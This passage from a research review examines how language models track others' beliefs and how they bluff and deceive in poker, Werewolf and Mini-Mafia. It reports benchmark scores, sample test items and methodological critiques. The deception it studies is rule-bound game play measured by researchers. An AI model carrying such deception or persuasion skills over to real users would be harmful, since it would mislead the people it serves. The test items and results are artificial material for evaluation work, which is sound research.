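
R1's 14.5-point deficit on HiToM is still the most striking result in the table, and it comes entirely from the harder questions:

| Order | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 97.9 | 65.0 | 60.0 | 63.3 | 60.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.8 | 76.2 | 50.8 | 29.2 | 19.6 |

Gong and colleagues use the term "reasoning collapse" for cases where thinking for longer makes the answer worse. They found that R1's wrong answers on HiToM cluster around 8,000 to 10,000 characters, while its correct answers are usually much shorter.

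Another possible explanation is that many of the wrong answers were unfinished. Gong and colleagues limited output to 2,048 tokens wherever they could adjust the setting, whereas DeepSeek allowed R1 sixteen times as many during training. At four or five characters per token, 2,048 tokens is about 8,000 to 10,000 characters, which is exactly where the errors cluster. Neither the paper nor its appendix explains how the researchers scored answers that reached the limit.

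Their other experiments fit this explanation. When they stopped Qwen3-8B's thinking after 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its HiToM score rose from 48.1% to 70.6%, well above its score with thinking off. In another experiment, they made each model answer when it was about to write "wait" for the third time. The score of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 rose from 57.1% to 70.1%. Gong and colleagues take these gains as evidence that long thinking does harm, but both methods also guarantee that the model gives an answer.

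Users can set how much effort OpenAI's o3 spends on reasoning. Its HiToM score fell from 83.8% at the lowest setting to 69.3% at the highest. This is the paper's best evidence that too much reasoning hurts performance, unless the output limit also covered o3's hidden chain of thought, in which case the score may have fallen because o3 reached the limit. On ToMATO and ToMBench, the effort setting made almost no difference.

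The answer format mattered too. HiToM offers 15 options per question. Without them, the models had to name the location themselves:

| Model | With options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.9 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 48.1 | 62.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 55.7 | 51.0 |

For Qwen3-8B, this reverses the ranking of the two modes. Gong and colleagues read some of the models' reasoning and found that, when options were present, the models looked for ways to justify them instead of working through the story in order. That may be right, but going through 15 options also uses up tokens.

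Answer options do not affect all models in the same way. When You et al. added seven options to a set of harder belief questions, Claude Opus 5.5's score rose from 34.0% to 92.4%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fell from 36.2% to 30.0%. The ranking of models on a belief test may therefore change with the test's format.

You et al. checked HiToM's 120 fourth-order questions and found that only three have an effective order of four. For 85% of the 120, the right answer is also the answer to a shorter version of the question or the object's actual location. V3's score may have held steady at 60% to 65% from first to fourth order because it often answered a simpler question and happened to be right.

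The answer key is also unreliable. HiToM contains every question in two prompt formats, and for 55 of the fourth-order questions the two copies have different official answers. Gong and colleagues appear to have used both copies, because they count 233 shared correct answers at order zero, which has only 120 distinct questions. If so, a model that gives both copies of each question the same answer could score at most 77% at fourth order.

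The output limit fits the results better than Gong and colleagues' suggestion that reasoning fails on theory of mind because its intermediate steps are hard to check. The failures were worst on HiToM, where every step can be checked, and reasoning models did better on ToMBench, which has many questions about motives.

### When the belief is true

A model can pass every false-belief test by learning that the character in such stories is always mistaken. To detect this, researchers include true-belief stories, in which a character sees a marble being moved and so knows where it is.

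Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, tested both kinds using ParaphrasedToMi, a reworded version of an older benchmark called ToMi:

| Model | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5 | 28.5 | 64.0 |
| o1, low effort | 98.5 | 37.0 | 67.8 |
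| o1, high effort | 97.0 | 49.0 | 73.0 |
| GPT-4o | 38.5 | 80.5 | 59.5 |
| GPT-4o, told to reason step by step | 76.0 | 58.0 | 67.0 |

With more reasoning effort, o3-mini became much more likely to answer that the character was mistaken. That answer was right in one half of the test and wrong in the other, and the model's overall accuracy did not improve. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, shifted in the same direction when the researchers simply told it to reason step by step. But more effort improved o1's score on true beliefs, so longer reasoning doesn't always have this effect.

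Some answers marked wrong may also have been right. The program by You et al. agreed with the official answer on only 68% of the original ToMi's second-order questions that do not require theory of mind, a category known to contain labelling errors. If the reworded version inherited those errors, the true-belief scores are too low.

Familiar stories could produce the same bias. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that classic false-belief tests and their answers are all over the internet and probably in most training data. A well-known check is to change one detail so that the usual answer becomes wrong. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 example in which a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". GPT-3.5, an older model, correctly answered that a character who could not see inside would expect chocolate, but it often gave the same answer when the bag was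 transparent.

De Haan and colleagues wrote new variations of this kind, in case models had seen the published ones. Claude scored 10 out of 14 with thinking on and 7 with thinking off. Without thinking, it lost half a mark on each of six questions it got fully right with thinking. In one of these, Jake puts toys in a shoebox and writes "nike shoes" on it himself. Claude first answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes, then corrected itself when the researchers asked why.

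De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more robust without giving them a new form of theory of mind. They think verifiable-reward training helped produce this robustness. The self-corrections support the idea that Claude already had the ability, but do not show where the robustness came from, because Claude with thinking off has had the same training and 14 questions is a small sample.

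The thinking version still failed completely on two variations. In one, Adu leaves a flower *on* a chest, and Lin moves it while he is out. Because the flower is in plain view, Adu can see where it is as soon as he comes back. Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. All five models in the comparison, including R1 and GPT-5, failed this variation. De Haan and colleagues suspect that the models cannot picture the scene. The models could equally have shown the same bias as o3-mini and treated the story as the famous one.

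De Haan and colleagues also cite results from FANToM, a test in which people join and leave a conversation and so miss parts of it. A model gets credit for a conversation only if it answers every question about it correctly, which penalizes inconsistency. GPT-4o managed this for 11.1% of conversations and R1 for 37.9%. But Kim and colleagues got GPT-4o to 40.7% just by telling it to reason step by step, so R1's lead is weaker evidence for reasoning models than it looks.

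### Harder stories and newer models

You and colleagues wrote a new set of stories in which the effective order always matches the wording. They tested GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in September 2026, without answer options. The average scores were:

| Method | First order | Fourth order | Fifth order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 73.5 | 20.0 | 21.9 |
| Told to reason step by step | 90.3 | 39.3 | 34.8 |
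| Extended thinking | – | 60.5 | 57.9 |

The rows may not cover the same questions, because the direct answers include dialogue versions of the stories. The threefold difference at fourth order is still too large to dismiss. More thinking helps a great deal on stories that really require four steps, which is the opposite of what Gong and colleagues found on HiToM.

The models' mistakes suggest why writing out their reasoning helps. You et al. examined the answers that two open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, gave without a written chain of thought. On fourth-order questions, 75% of Gemma's errors and 50% of Qwen's were correct answers to a shorter version of the question. The models had stopped partway along the chain of beliefs, and written reasoning gives them more chance to finish it. People also find these questions hard, and twenty volunteers who could not reread the stories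 got 6.7% of the fourth-order questions right.

Kim and colleagues improved how well an ordinary, non-reasoning model keeps track of who saw what. Their method, thought-tracing, has the model go through a story one step at a time and note what a character could perceive. The model proposes four hypotheses about the character's thoughts, then gives more weight to those that best explain what the character does next. This raised GPT-4o's score on ParaphrasedToMi from 59.5% to 76.0%, above R1's 68.3% and o1's best score of 73.0%. Leaving out the notes on perception lowered the scores of the three models tested by 12.8 to 19.5 points, so keeping track of who saw what accounted for much of the benefit.

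Acting on another person's belief may be harder than answering a question about it. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model try to choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. Suppose one plays a baker, the other plays a chemist, and the words are "bread", "molecule", "yeast" and "house". If each knows the other's job, "yeast" is the natural choice because it suits both. If only the baker knows, she should choose "molecule", since the chemist has no reason to think of baking. If neither knows, the best choice is "house", a common word unrelated to either job.

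Gemini 3.1 Pro coordinated almost perfectly in the first two situations. It struggled when neither player knew the other's job, unless it was prompted to consider the other player's knowledge. Most of the other 13 models succeeded only 20% to 30% of the time when one player knew more, often because they treated private knowledge as shared. Gemini is probably much larger than the others, so its lead is not evidence about reasoning training.

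A simple prompt can also make a large difference in games. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), models played an employee who decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, averaged 18.5 points per round. When the researchers asked it to predict the employer's move and then played the best response to that prediction, it averaged 27.8, about the same as the reasoning model GPT-5 (26.6) and the human players.

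These results show that step-by-step reasoning helps models track who saw what, if they have room to finish. Ordinary models can get some of this benefit through prompting. At fourth order, extended thinking added 21 points over step-by-step prompting. This is the best hint that training models to reason also helps, though the gain may have come just from letting them write more.

### Reading motives

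The gains are much smaller for motives. ToMBench sorts its questions by the mental state involved, so it is possible to see where reasoning helped in Gong and colleagues' tests. The table gives the advantage of R1 over V3, and of each Qwen3 model with thinking on, in percentage points:

| Type of question | R1 over V3 | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | +9.0 | +17.7 | +2.6 |
| Knowledge | +11.4 | −7.6 | +7.2 |
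| Emotion | +2.6 | +2.8 | +4.8 |
| Intention | +1.5 | +1.1 | −0.6 |
| Desire | −2.2 | +1.7 | −3.9 |
| Non-literal communication | −2.0 | +0.8 | +0.7 |

Reasoning helped most with inferring beliefs and made little difference to inferring intentions and desires. This is roughly what one would expect if reasoning mainly helped models keep track of information.

Most of the apparent harm from thinking on ToMATO disappeared when Gong and colleagues cut the thinking short. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 64.8% to 70.0%, compared with 70.5% without thinking. Qwen3-32B's rose from 71.4% to 72.8%, compared with 73.2% without thinking. Thinking about these conversations seems to be neither useful nor especially harmful.

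ToMATO's questions may not detect a real improvement anyway. In one conversation, Liam tells a struggling friend, "I can tell when something's bothering you. What's really going on?" One option is that he feels frustrated and worried that his friend is hiding something. Another is that he feels anxious about raising a sensitive subject but wants to help. Both are reasonable, so a model that understood people better would not necessarily choose the official answer.

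De Haan and colleagues tested Claude with stories that psychologists wrote for people, involving lies, jokes, sarcasm and bluffs. Claude scored about 95% with thinking on or off, so the test was too easy to show much difference. In one story, a boy cleaning the kitchen spills flour everywhere, and his father remarks on how clean it is. In one answer with thinking on, Claude considered sarcasm but decided that the father had not noticed the mess.

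MMToM-QA, a test about a person searching a house for an object, shows the clearest contrast between inferring beliefs and inferring goals. Some questions ask where the person believes something is, and others ask what they are looking for. Kim and colleagues found that o3-mini at high effort answered 97.1% of the belief questions correctly but only 44.9% of the goal questions. R1 scored 73.5% on beliefs and 24.5% on goals, the lowest goal score of any model without thought-tracing. On goals, o1 scored 51% to 60%, depending on the version and effort setting, but GPT-4o scored within that range, at 56.1%, when told to reason step by step.

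Kim and colleagues tried thought-tracing on four models, and it raised the belief scores and lowered the goal scores of all four. When a person kept coming across the same object without picking it up, the models often concluded that the person was looking for it, while most people would conclude that the person was not.

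## Bluffing in poker

A bluff is a bet on a hand that would probably lose if the opponent called. A player can work out the right number of bluffs with a short calculation, but also has to judge what the opponent might hold and how the opponent will interpret the bet.

### How often to bluff

Take the last bet of a hand, with 10 chips in the pot. The bettor has an unbeatable hand half the time and a worthless one the other half, and can bet 10 chips or check, which means betting nothing. The caller has a middling hand that beats only the worthless one, and has to call or fold. A call risks 10 chips to win 20 (the pot plus the bet). If a share b of the bets are bluffs, the average profit from calling is:

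20b − 10(1 − b) = 30b − 10

When a player bets 10 chips into a pot of 10 and one such bet in three is a bluff, the caller does equally well by calling or folding. If half the bets are bluffs, each call earns 5 chips on average. If none are, each call loses 10 chips, so the caller can fold every time and the bettor's best hands never win more than the pot. For other bet sizes, the break-even share of bluffs is bet / (pot + 2 × bet), so a bet of half the pot should be a bluff one time in four.

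To get one bluff in three bets, the bettor should bet every strong hand and half of the worthless ones. But if the caller could predict which half, the caller would call only the bluffs. The bettor's safest method is to flip a coin whenever the hand is worthless, which is a mixed strategy. The table shows how many chips the bettor collects on average:

| With a worthless hand, the bettor | Caller always calls | Caller always folds | Caller calls half the time |
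|---|---|---|---|
| Never bluffs | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Bluffs half the time | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Always bluffs | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |

The coin flip guarantees the bettor 7.5 chips. An opponent who knew that the bettor never bluffs would always fold, and one who knew that the bettor always bluffs would always call, leaving the bettor with only 5 chips in either case. Never bluffing and always bluffing therefore each have an exploitability of 2.5 chips per hand, which is how much more a perfectly informed opponent wins than it would against optimal play.

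Playing it safe can also earn less than exploiting an opponent's habits. Against somebody who calls everything, the coin flip earns 7.5 chips, while never bluffing earns 10. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a specialised agent that learned to profit from such habits in two small poker games while staying competitive against equilibrium play.

A model that is good at mathematics should be able to do all of this when the probabilities are given. In a real game, a player isn't told how often the opponent has a strong hand, and has to infer from the betting which hands the opponent could hold, known as the opponent's range. The player also has to consider its own range, because whether a bluff is sound depends on how it would have played its strong hands. It also has to randomize its actions, even if its reasoning points to a single best move.

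### Playing a near-perfect opponent

*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player has two private cards, the players share up to five more, and they can bet any amount up to all their chips. The opponent was GTO Wizard AI (GTO stands for "game-theory optimal"), a program that learned to approximate a Nash equilibrium by playing against itself. Each model played 5,000 hands without tools.

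The benchmark measures results in big blinds per 100 hands, a big blind being the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. Strong professionals win around 5 per 100. Because 5,000 hands are too few to average out the luck of the cards, Provost and colleagues used a correction called AIVAT, which needs only about a tenth as many hands for the same precision. GPT-5.4, for example, finished ahead by 29.1 big blinds per 100 hands. Counting the result over all possible hands, instead of only those dealt, reduces this to 5.5. AIVAT then subtracts 9.6 for lucky cards and 13.8 for lucky choices by the opponent, which leaves a loss of 17.8.

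| Player | Big blinds per 100 hands | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | −16.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | −17.8 | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | −57.5 | 6.9 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −60.0 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | −60.9 | 7.6 |
| Folding every hand | −64.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 | 13.1 |

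Every model lost, but GPT-5.3 lost far less than GPT-4 had. Turning reasoning on cut GPT-5.4's losses by 69%, much more than chance could explain. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 did about as well as the older GPT-4o and not clearly better than folding every hand. OpenAI's progress at poker since GPT-4o therefore seems to depend on chain-of-thought reasoning.

We would expect this result if reasoning training had carried over to poker, but it doesn't prove that it did, because both settings of GPT-5.4 had the same training. Grok 4's result also shows that reasoning doesn't guarantee good play.

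### Why a fixed opponent can't detect bad bluffing

In the earlier example, if the caller calls half the time, the bettor wins 7.5 chips on average whether the bettor bluffs always, never or in the right proportion, so the winnings don't show how well the bettor bluffs. GTO Wizard AI has a similar limitation as a test opponent because it plays close to an equilibrium and does not adapt to its opponent.

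Provost and colleagues distinguish between two mistakes: choosing a move that loses chips even against perfect play, and choosing sound moves in the wrong proportions. Somebody who always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors makes only the second mistake. They break even against an opponent who plays at random, but lose every round to one who notices and plays paper. The benchmark penalises only the first kind of mistake, so a model could bluff far too rarely and still get a good score.

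The models show signs of this problem. When the opponent opened with a raise, GPT-5.3 raised again only with its best hands and called with almost all the others it played. An observant opponent could fold to the second raise. The models also tended to look for the best move with the hand they held, without accounting for the rest of their range. Provost and colleagues think this near-deterministic play makes the models highly exploitable, but they did not measure how much an opponent could gain from it.

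### Honest bids in Liar's Poker

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) tested models on a small version of Liar's Poker, a game built around bluffing. Two players each get three secret digits from 1 to 3. They take turns bidding on how many times a digit appears across both hands, and each bid must be higher than the last. If the opponent challenges, the bidder can stand by the bid or make one higher bid. The bidder wins if the digit in the final bid appears at least as many times as they bid.

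Suppose a player holds two 2s. A bid of "three 2s" is correct if the opponent has at least one, which has a probability of 1 − (2/3)³, or 70%. A bid of "four 2s" needs the opponent to have at least two, which has a probability of 26%. A player who bids only when the odds are above 50% will never bid four here. This player rarely makes a foolish bid, but every bid reveals something about the hand.

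Dewey and colleagues trained an agent called Solly by self-play, and it roughly matched elite human players. In 1,000 hands against each of two OpenAI models, Solly won 55% against the reasoning model o3 and 60% against the non-reasoning GPT-4.1. If the two models were equally good, a gap that large would appear only about 2% of the time.

The models' written reasoning suggests that o3 did better because it used expected values to choose its bids, whereas GPT-4.1 was vague about probability and did not explicitly calculate the odds. Successful bids accounted for 53% of o3's wins and 34% of GPT-4.1's. But both models bid deterministically and generally assumed that nobody was bluffing. Dewey and colleagues found no sign that either model looked for patterns in earlier rounds or considered whether bluffing now might help later.

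Honest bidding was especially harmful with three players. When two copies of o3 played Solly, one copy won 15 units per 100 rounds, while the other lost 12 and Solly lost 3. The winning copy sat where it could use the other copy's bids, which closely reflected the digits in that copy's hand.

A later version of the paper adds GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and all three still lost to Solly. Most models improved when the researchers put Solly's probabilities for each move into the prompt, and some then came out ahead. Evidently, they could make good use of a mixed strategy that they had not produced on their own.

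Dewey and colleagues also estimated Solly's exploitability by training other agents to beat a frozen copy of it, and those agents won about 55% of hands. The researchers did not do this for the language models. It would be expensive, since the training took a million steps and 5,000 hands with GPT-5.4 cost Provost and colleagues $1,915.

### Sounding like a professional

In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined the reasoning behind language models' moves in Leduc hold'em, a much-simplified game, and limit Texas hold'em, in which the rules fix the bet sizes. They found that models relied on rules of thumb, got facts wrong and sometimes acted against their own reasoning. GPT-4o reasoned that it should fold a king and a ten because the hand was weak, although the hand had about a 60% chance of winning. Qwen2.5-3B correctly reasoned that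 it should fold a ten and a three, but then raised.

To measure these faults, Dai and colleagues had a language model rate samples of reasoning from 0 to 2, where higher is better. They also recorded each model's average result in chips against four conventional poker programs:

| Measure | GPT-4.1-mini, Leduc | o4-mini, Leduc | GPT-4.1-mini, limit | o4-mini, limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles over rules of thumb | 0.98 | 1.80 | 0.95 | 1.57 |
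| Correct facts | 1.73 | 1.56 | 1.61 | 1.65 |
| Action matches reasoning | 1.87 | 1.85 | 1.87 | 1.88 |
| Average chips | +14.0 | −2.6 | −46.7 | −42.2 |

The reasoning model o4-mini argued much more like a professional than GPT-4.1-mini did, but it was no more accurate overall and had no clear advantage in chips. The ratings of their reasoning are rough because they rest on 20 samples per model and GPT-4.1-mini judged its own reasoning as well as the others', though it rated o4-mini above itself. Both models also had only a small gap between reasoning and action, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B did worse, scoring 1.53 in Leduc and 1.60 in limit hold'em.

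Dai and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B on poker itself, using expert reasoning and reinforcement learning. In limit hold'em, its rating for principled reasoning rose from 1.00 to 1.88, but its rating for correct facts rose only from 0.87 to 1.12. Its average loss fell from 121.6 chips to 77.6. When they instead trained it to consult a solver, a program that calculates near-equilibrium moves, it won an average of 45.0 chips.

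### Scoring the bluffs themselves

Singla, Garg and Singh (2026), in *Poker Arena*, tried to score bluffing separately from winning. Seven models played 50 tournaments of up to 20 hands. The researchers counted a bet or raise as a bluff if the player had less than a 35% chance of winning after the first shared cards appeared. The score is a weighted sum:

| Component | Weight | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
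| Share of bluffs that made everyone fold | 0.40 | 4 of 6 |
| Share that a judge model considered intentional | 0.25 | 6 of 6 |
| Share made when the shared cards favoured a bluff | 0.20 | 5 of 6 |
| Half the rate of weak calls, divided by the rate of bluffs | 0.15 | 0.955 |

Grok had the highest total of any model, 0.83, but that score is based on six bluffs, and Singla and colleagues require 20 for full confidence. One more failed bluff would have lowered the score by about 0.07.

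The judge model reads the player's private reasoning and decides whether the player knew that its hand was weak. This helps to distinguish bluffs from mistakes, but it also rewards models for explaining themselves. The judge was GPT-5.4-mini and one of the players was GPT-5.4, although Singla and colleagues say that they chose a judge from a model family that was not competing.

The formula never compares how often a model bluffs with how often it should, which is a worse problem than its judge. The last component even favours models that hardly ever bluff. Grok bluffed on 5.5% of its bets and raises after the first shared cards were dealt. If it had bluffed on a third of them, that component would have fallen from 0.955 to about 0.16, whereas making more calls with weak hands would have raised the component. A high score is therefore poor evidence of a sound mixed strategy.

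### Why newer models lose less

Better calculation is the best-supported explanation for the progress. It fits what o3 wrote during Liar's Poker, and it could explain why GPT-5.4 needs its chain of thought to play well. *Poker Arena* provides weak evidence for the same explanation. Its prompts stated the chance of winning a player needed for a call to be profitable, so the models had less arithmetic to do. DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen3 Max, both playing without extended reasoning, finished in a statistical tie with the reasoning models GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But 1,000 hands are only enough to detect large differences.

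Newer models also make milder mistakes when reading their cards. GPT-4 once described a board with three fives as five of a kind, while GPT-5.3 mistakes cards of different suits for cards of the same suit, or the reverse, in about 2% of hands. The notation may partly explain this mistake. "Qd9s" means the queen of diamonds and the nine of spades, but poker players write "Q9s", with "s" for "suited", to mean a queen and nine of the same suit. In all five examples of this mistake that Provost and colleagues print, the second card is a spade.

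These misreadings cannot account for much of GPT-5.3's remaining losses. It misreads about two hands in every 100, so each misreading would have to cost 8 big blinds to explain a loss of 16 big blinds per 100 hands, and confusing suits rarely costs that much. Models do still make serious errors, though. Claude Opus 4.6 once held a four with two more fours on the board, a very strong hand, and described it as a king and a queen with no pair.

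Li, Wang and Huang (2026), in *PokerSkill*, tested how much models improve when a program reads the situation for them. It identifies the player's hand and the state of the betting, retrieves advice written by expert players, and narrows the choice to a few reasonable moves. In April and May 2026 they tested this on two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and on Claude Opus 4.6, all against GTO Wizard AI. The results are in big blinds per 100 hands:

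| Player | Without help | With PokerSkill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 | −5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 | −8.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | −8.0 |
| The rules with no language model | – | −13.2 |

Without help, GPT-5.5 was not measurably better than GPT-5.3 and did only as well as always playing the first move on a rulebook's list. The help cut the models' losses by 49% to 61% without changing their weights. Li and colleagues conclude that the models know a lot about poker but struggle to decide which principle applies to a given hand. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from reading the cards correctly, because the models received expert advice at the same time.

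There is little evidence that newer models have become better at reading opponents, though they can do it occasionally. In one *Poker Arena* tournament, Claude made a large raise because, according to its notes, a particular opponent folded to such raises, and that opponent folded. But when Singla and colleagues tested whether notes from an earlier tournament helped, they found no statistically significant differences. GPT-5.4 won more with the notes, and Claude and Kimi K2 won less.

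Leaderboards do not answer the question either. Vals AI's *Poker Agent* rated GPT-5.2 highest of 17 models over 20,000 hands, but the rating does not show which skills produced it. Skill at poker also may not extend to deceiving people in conversation. Game Arena's poker ranking differs from its ranking for Werewolf, a game in which players deceive each other through conversation.

None of these studies isolates the effect of training on mathematics or code by comparing a reasoning model with the model it was trained from. Dai and colleagues tested one model before and after training, but they trained it on poker. Zhou and colleagues came closer by training on economics questions, but their poker test was too small to settle the question.

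## Deceiving and detecting deception in group games

Unlike poker players, who can bluff silently, players in a hidden-role game such as Werewolf have to lie in conversation, where the others can question them.

### Three skills in one game

In Game Arena's eight-player version of Werewolf, the two werewolves secretly choose a player to kill each night, the Doctor picks a player to protect, and the Seer learns one player's role. In the morning, a moderator announces who died. The survivors then speak in turn for up to two rounds and vote on who to exile. The village wins by exiling both werewolves, and the werewolves win once they make up half of the survivors.

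Lying, detecting lies and persuading a group are separate skills in this game. A werewolf needs a story that is still consistent two days later. A villager has to notice when two players' stories contradict each other. A Seer who has found a werewolf knows that the player is lying, but she has to convince the others without getting killed.

In *SOCIALGYM*, He, Zhou and Sap (2026) show how much the outcome depends on persuasion by replaying 270 six-player games without the discussion phase. The Seer still voted for a werewolf 60% of the time, but the other villagers' accuracy fell from 53% to 40%, about the same as voting at random. The werewolves' win rate rose from 56% to 73%.

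The researchers also replaced each discussion turn with private reasoning that no other player could see, and the werewolves still won 69% of the games. Extra thinking helped villagers little when they had learned nothing new, so better private reasoning can help only to a limited extent in this game.

### Scoring players on unequal teams

Win rates can mislead because the two sides rarely have equal chances. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had one model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, play all eight seats in 500 games under the standard rules, and the village won 73.4% of them. In pilot tests, models had found an easy strategy in which the Seer reveals herself at once and the Doctor protects her every night. The researchers therefore banned the Doctor from protecting himself or protecting the same player two nights in a row. They also rotated the speaking order and changed the rules so that a tied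 vote eliminated nobody. With these changes, the village won 56.7% of games.

Even when the sides are nearly equal, an overall win rate can hide large differences in skill. Six of the eight players belong to the village, so a model plays on that side in about three-quarters of its games. These invented win rates (in percent) show how three very different players could end up with the same total:

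| Player | On the village side | As a werewolf | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average at both | 57 | 43 | 53.5 |
| Good detective, poor liar | 60 | 34 | 53.5 |
| Poor detective, good liar | 52 | 58 | 53.5 |

Role-specific ratings avoid this problem by comparing models only with other models in the same role. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues treat the evaluation as a game between three imaginary players. One player picks a role, and the other two each pick a model, aiming for the higher win rate in that role. The first player's score is the gap between the two models' win rates, so this player favours roles that separate good models from bad ones. If every model wins 57% of its games as Doctor, that role gets little weight. A model's final rating is its average advantage over the models and roles that come up in an equilibrium of this game. The ratings therefore depend on which models take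 part, and adding one that is very good at lying could change every model's rating.

Here, the corrected ratings ranked the eight models in the same order as ordinary Elo ratings, but the role-specific ratings still showed where models failed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning did badly as the Seer, which suggests that they struggled to share private information without drawing suspicion. GPT-5 mini did badly in every role.

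The researchers learned very little from simpler measures of behaviour. Nearly all the models scored close to 100% on successful voting, because capable models agree on a target during the discussion and then vote together. A model may also vote against its own conclusion to keep its role hidden. The Seer's survival rate is also a poor measure, because sacrificing the Seer is sometimes the winning move.

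The choice of opponents can affect results more than the choice of measure. He et al. found that GPT-5 mini won 89% of its games as the werewolves when other models played the villagers, but only 37% when it played both sides.

### Three games, three rankings

Game Arena shows how much a model's rank can change from one game to another. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues chose leading models as of February 2026. Each pair of models played 40 games of chess, ten models played 900,000 hands of poker in total, and eight models played 31,472 games of Werewolf.

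| Model | Chess (Elo) | Poker (big blinds per 100 hands) | Werewolf (rating) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1325 | −15.2 | +0.10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1297 | +5.5 | −0.36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +46.6 | −1.12% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +17.6 | −1.31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | +12.8 | −3.67% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 632 | −19.2 | −5.23% |
| Grok 4 | 773 | +27.1 | −5.28% |
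| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −94.9 | −6.78% |
| o3 | 1009 | +29.7 | – |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | −10.1 | – |

An eleventh model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 122 at chess and did not play the other games. The chess scale sets the weakest model at 0, and a lead of 400 Elo points means ten-to-one odds. Gemini 3 Pro leads GPT-5.2 by 392 Elo points, which implies that it would score about 90% of the points in a match between them. Most Werewolf ratings are negative because the method mainly compares models with the strongest ones.

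Gemini 3 Pro came first at chess and Werewolf but lost money at poker. GPT-5.2 won the most at poker and was the only model with a winning record against all nine opponents. Grok 4 came third at poker and second to last at Werewolf.

Across the eight models that played all three games, the rank correlation is 0.62 between chess and Werewolf, 0.21 between poker and Werewolf, and 0.02 between chess and poker, where 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means reversed rankings. Surprisingly, the Werewolf ranking looks more like the chess ranking than the poker ranking, even though chess involves no deception. But with eight models, a correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so even 0.62 could be due to chance.

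Playing style explains part of the reordering in poker. When the opponent opened with a raise, Gemini 3 Pro folded 43.8% of its hands and raised again with 6.0%, while GPT-5.2 folded 7.6% and raised again with 35.4%. Folding as often as Gemini did loses chips in a two-player game, because each player must put in a forced bet every hand. Gemini's losses may therefore reflect its caution more than its ability to deceive, though a player who rarely raises also rarely bluffs.

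Because poker is zero-sum, a model's winnings also depend on how badly its opponents play. GPT-5 mini alone accounts for 68% of the losing models' combined losses. It opened 98% of its hands with a raise and then played them badly. The models could see both players' cards after every hand and kept this history for 100 hands at a time, which gave good players a chance to exploit such habits. GPT-5.2's win rate, about nine times that of a strong professional, is a sign of weak opponents, since even the later GPT-5.3 lost to GTO Wizard AI.

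The chess ranking partly measures how well a model keeps track of the board. The models received the current position and all previous moves, but no list of legal moves. A model lost if it gave four invalid moves in a row. DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently needed more than five retries per game. Memorised openings do not explain the ranking, because it barely changed when the researchers started the games from 20 different openings.

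### Lying and detecting, scored separately

In *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, Costa and Vicente (2025) reduced the hidden-role game to three players who each need a different skill. Their game, Mini-Mafia, starts with a mafioso, a detective and two villagers. During the night, the mafioso always kills one villager and the detective always learns who the mafioso is. The three survivors discuss for two rounds and then vote. The mafioso and the detective normally vote against each other, so the remaining villager decides the game.

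The researchers give each model three scores: *m* for deceiving as the mafioso, *d* for disclosing the truth as the detective, and *v* for detecting as the villager. The probability *p* that the mafioso wins then follows from one formula:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = v × (m − d)

Suppose the detective is one unit more convincing than the mafioso, so that m − d = −1. If the villager cannot tell them apart (v = 0), the mafioso wins half the time. The mafioso wins 27% of the time when v = 1 and 12% when v = 2.

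Costa and Vicente fitted these scores to 14,000 games between ten models. On combinations of models left out of the fit, the formula cut the squared prediction error by 77% compared with a constant guess. Their raw win counts are easier to read than the fitted scores. The table shows average win rates in percent for seven of the models, with 500 games per model in each role:

| Model | Deceiving | Disclosing | Detecting |
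|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 40 | 71 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 37 | 72 | 72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36 | 71 | 54 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 35 | 73 | 84 |
| GPT-5 mini | 28 | 74 | 58 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 25 | 68 | 59 |
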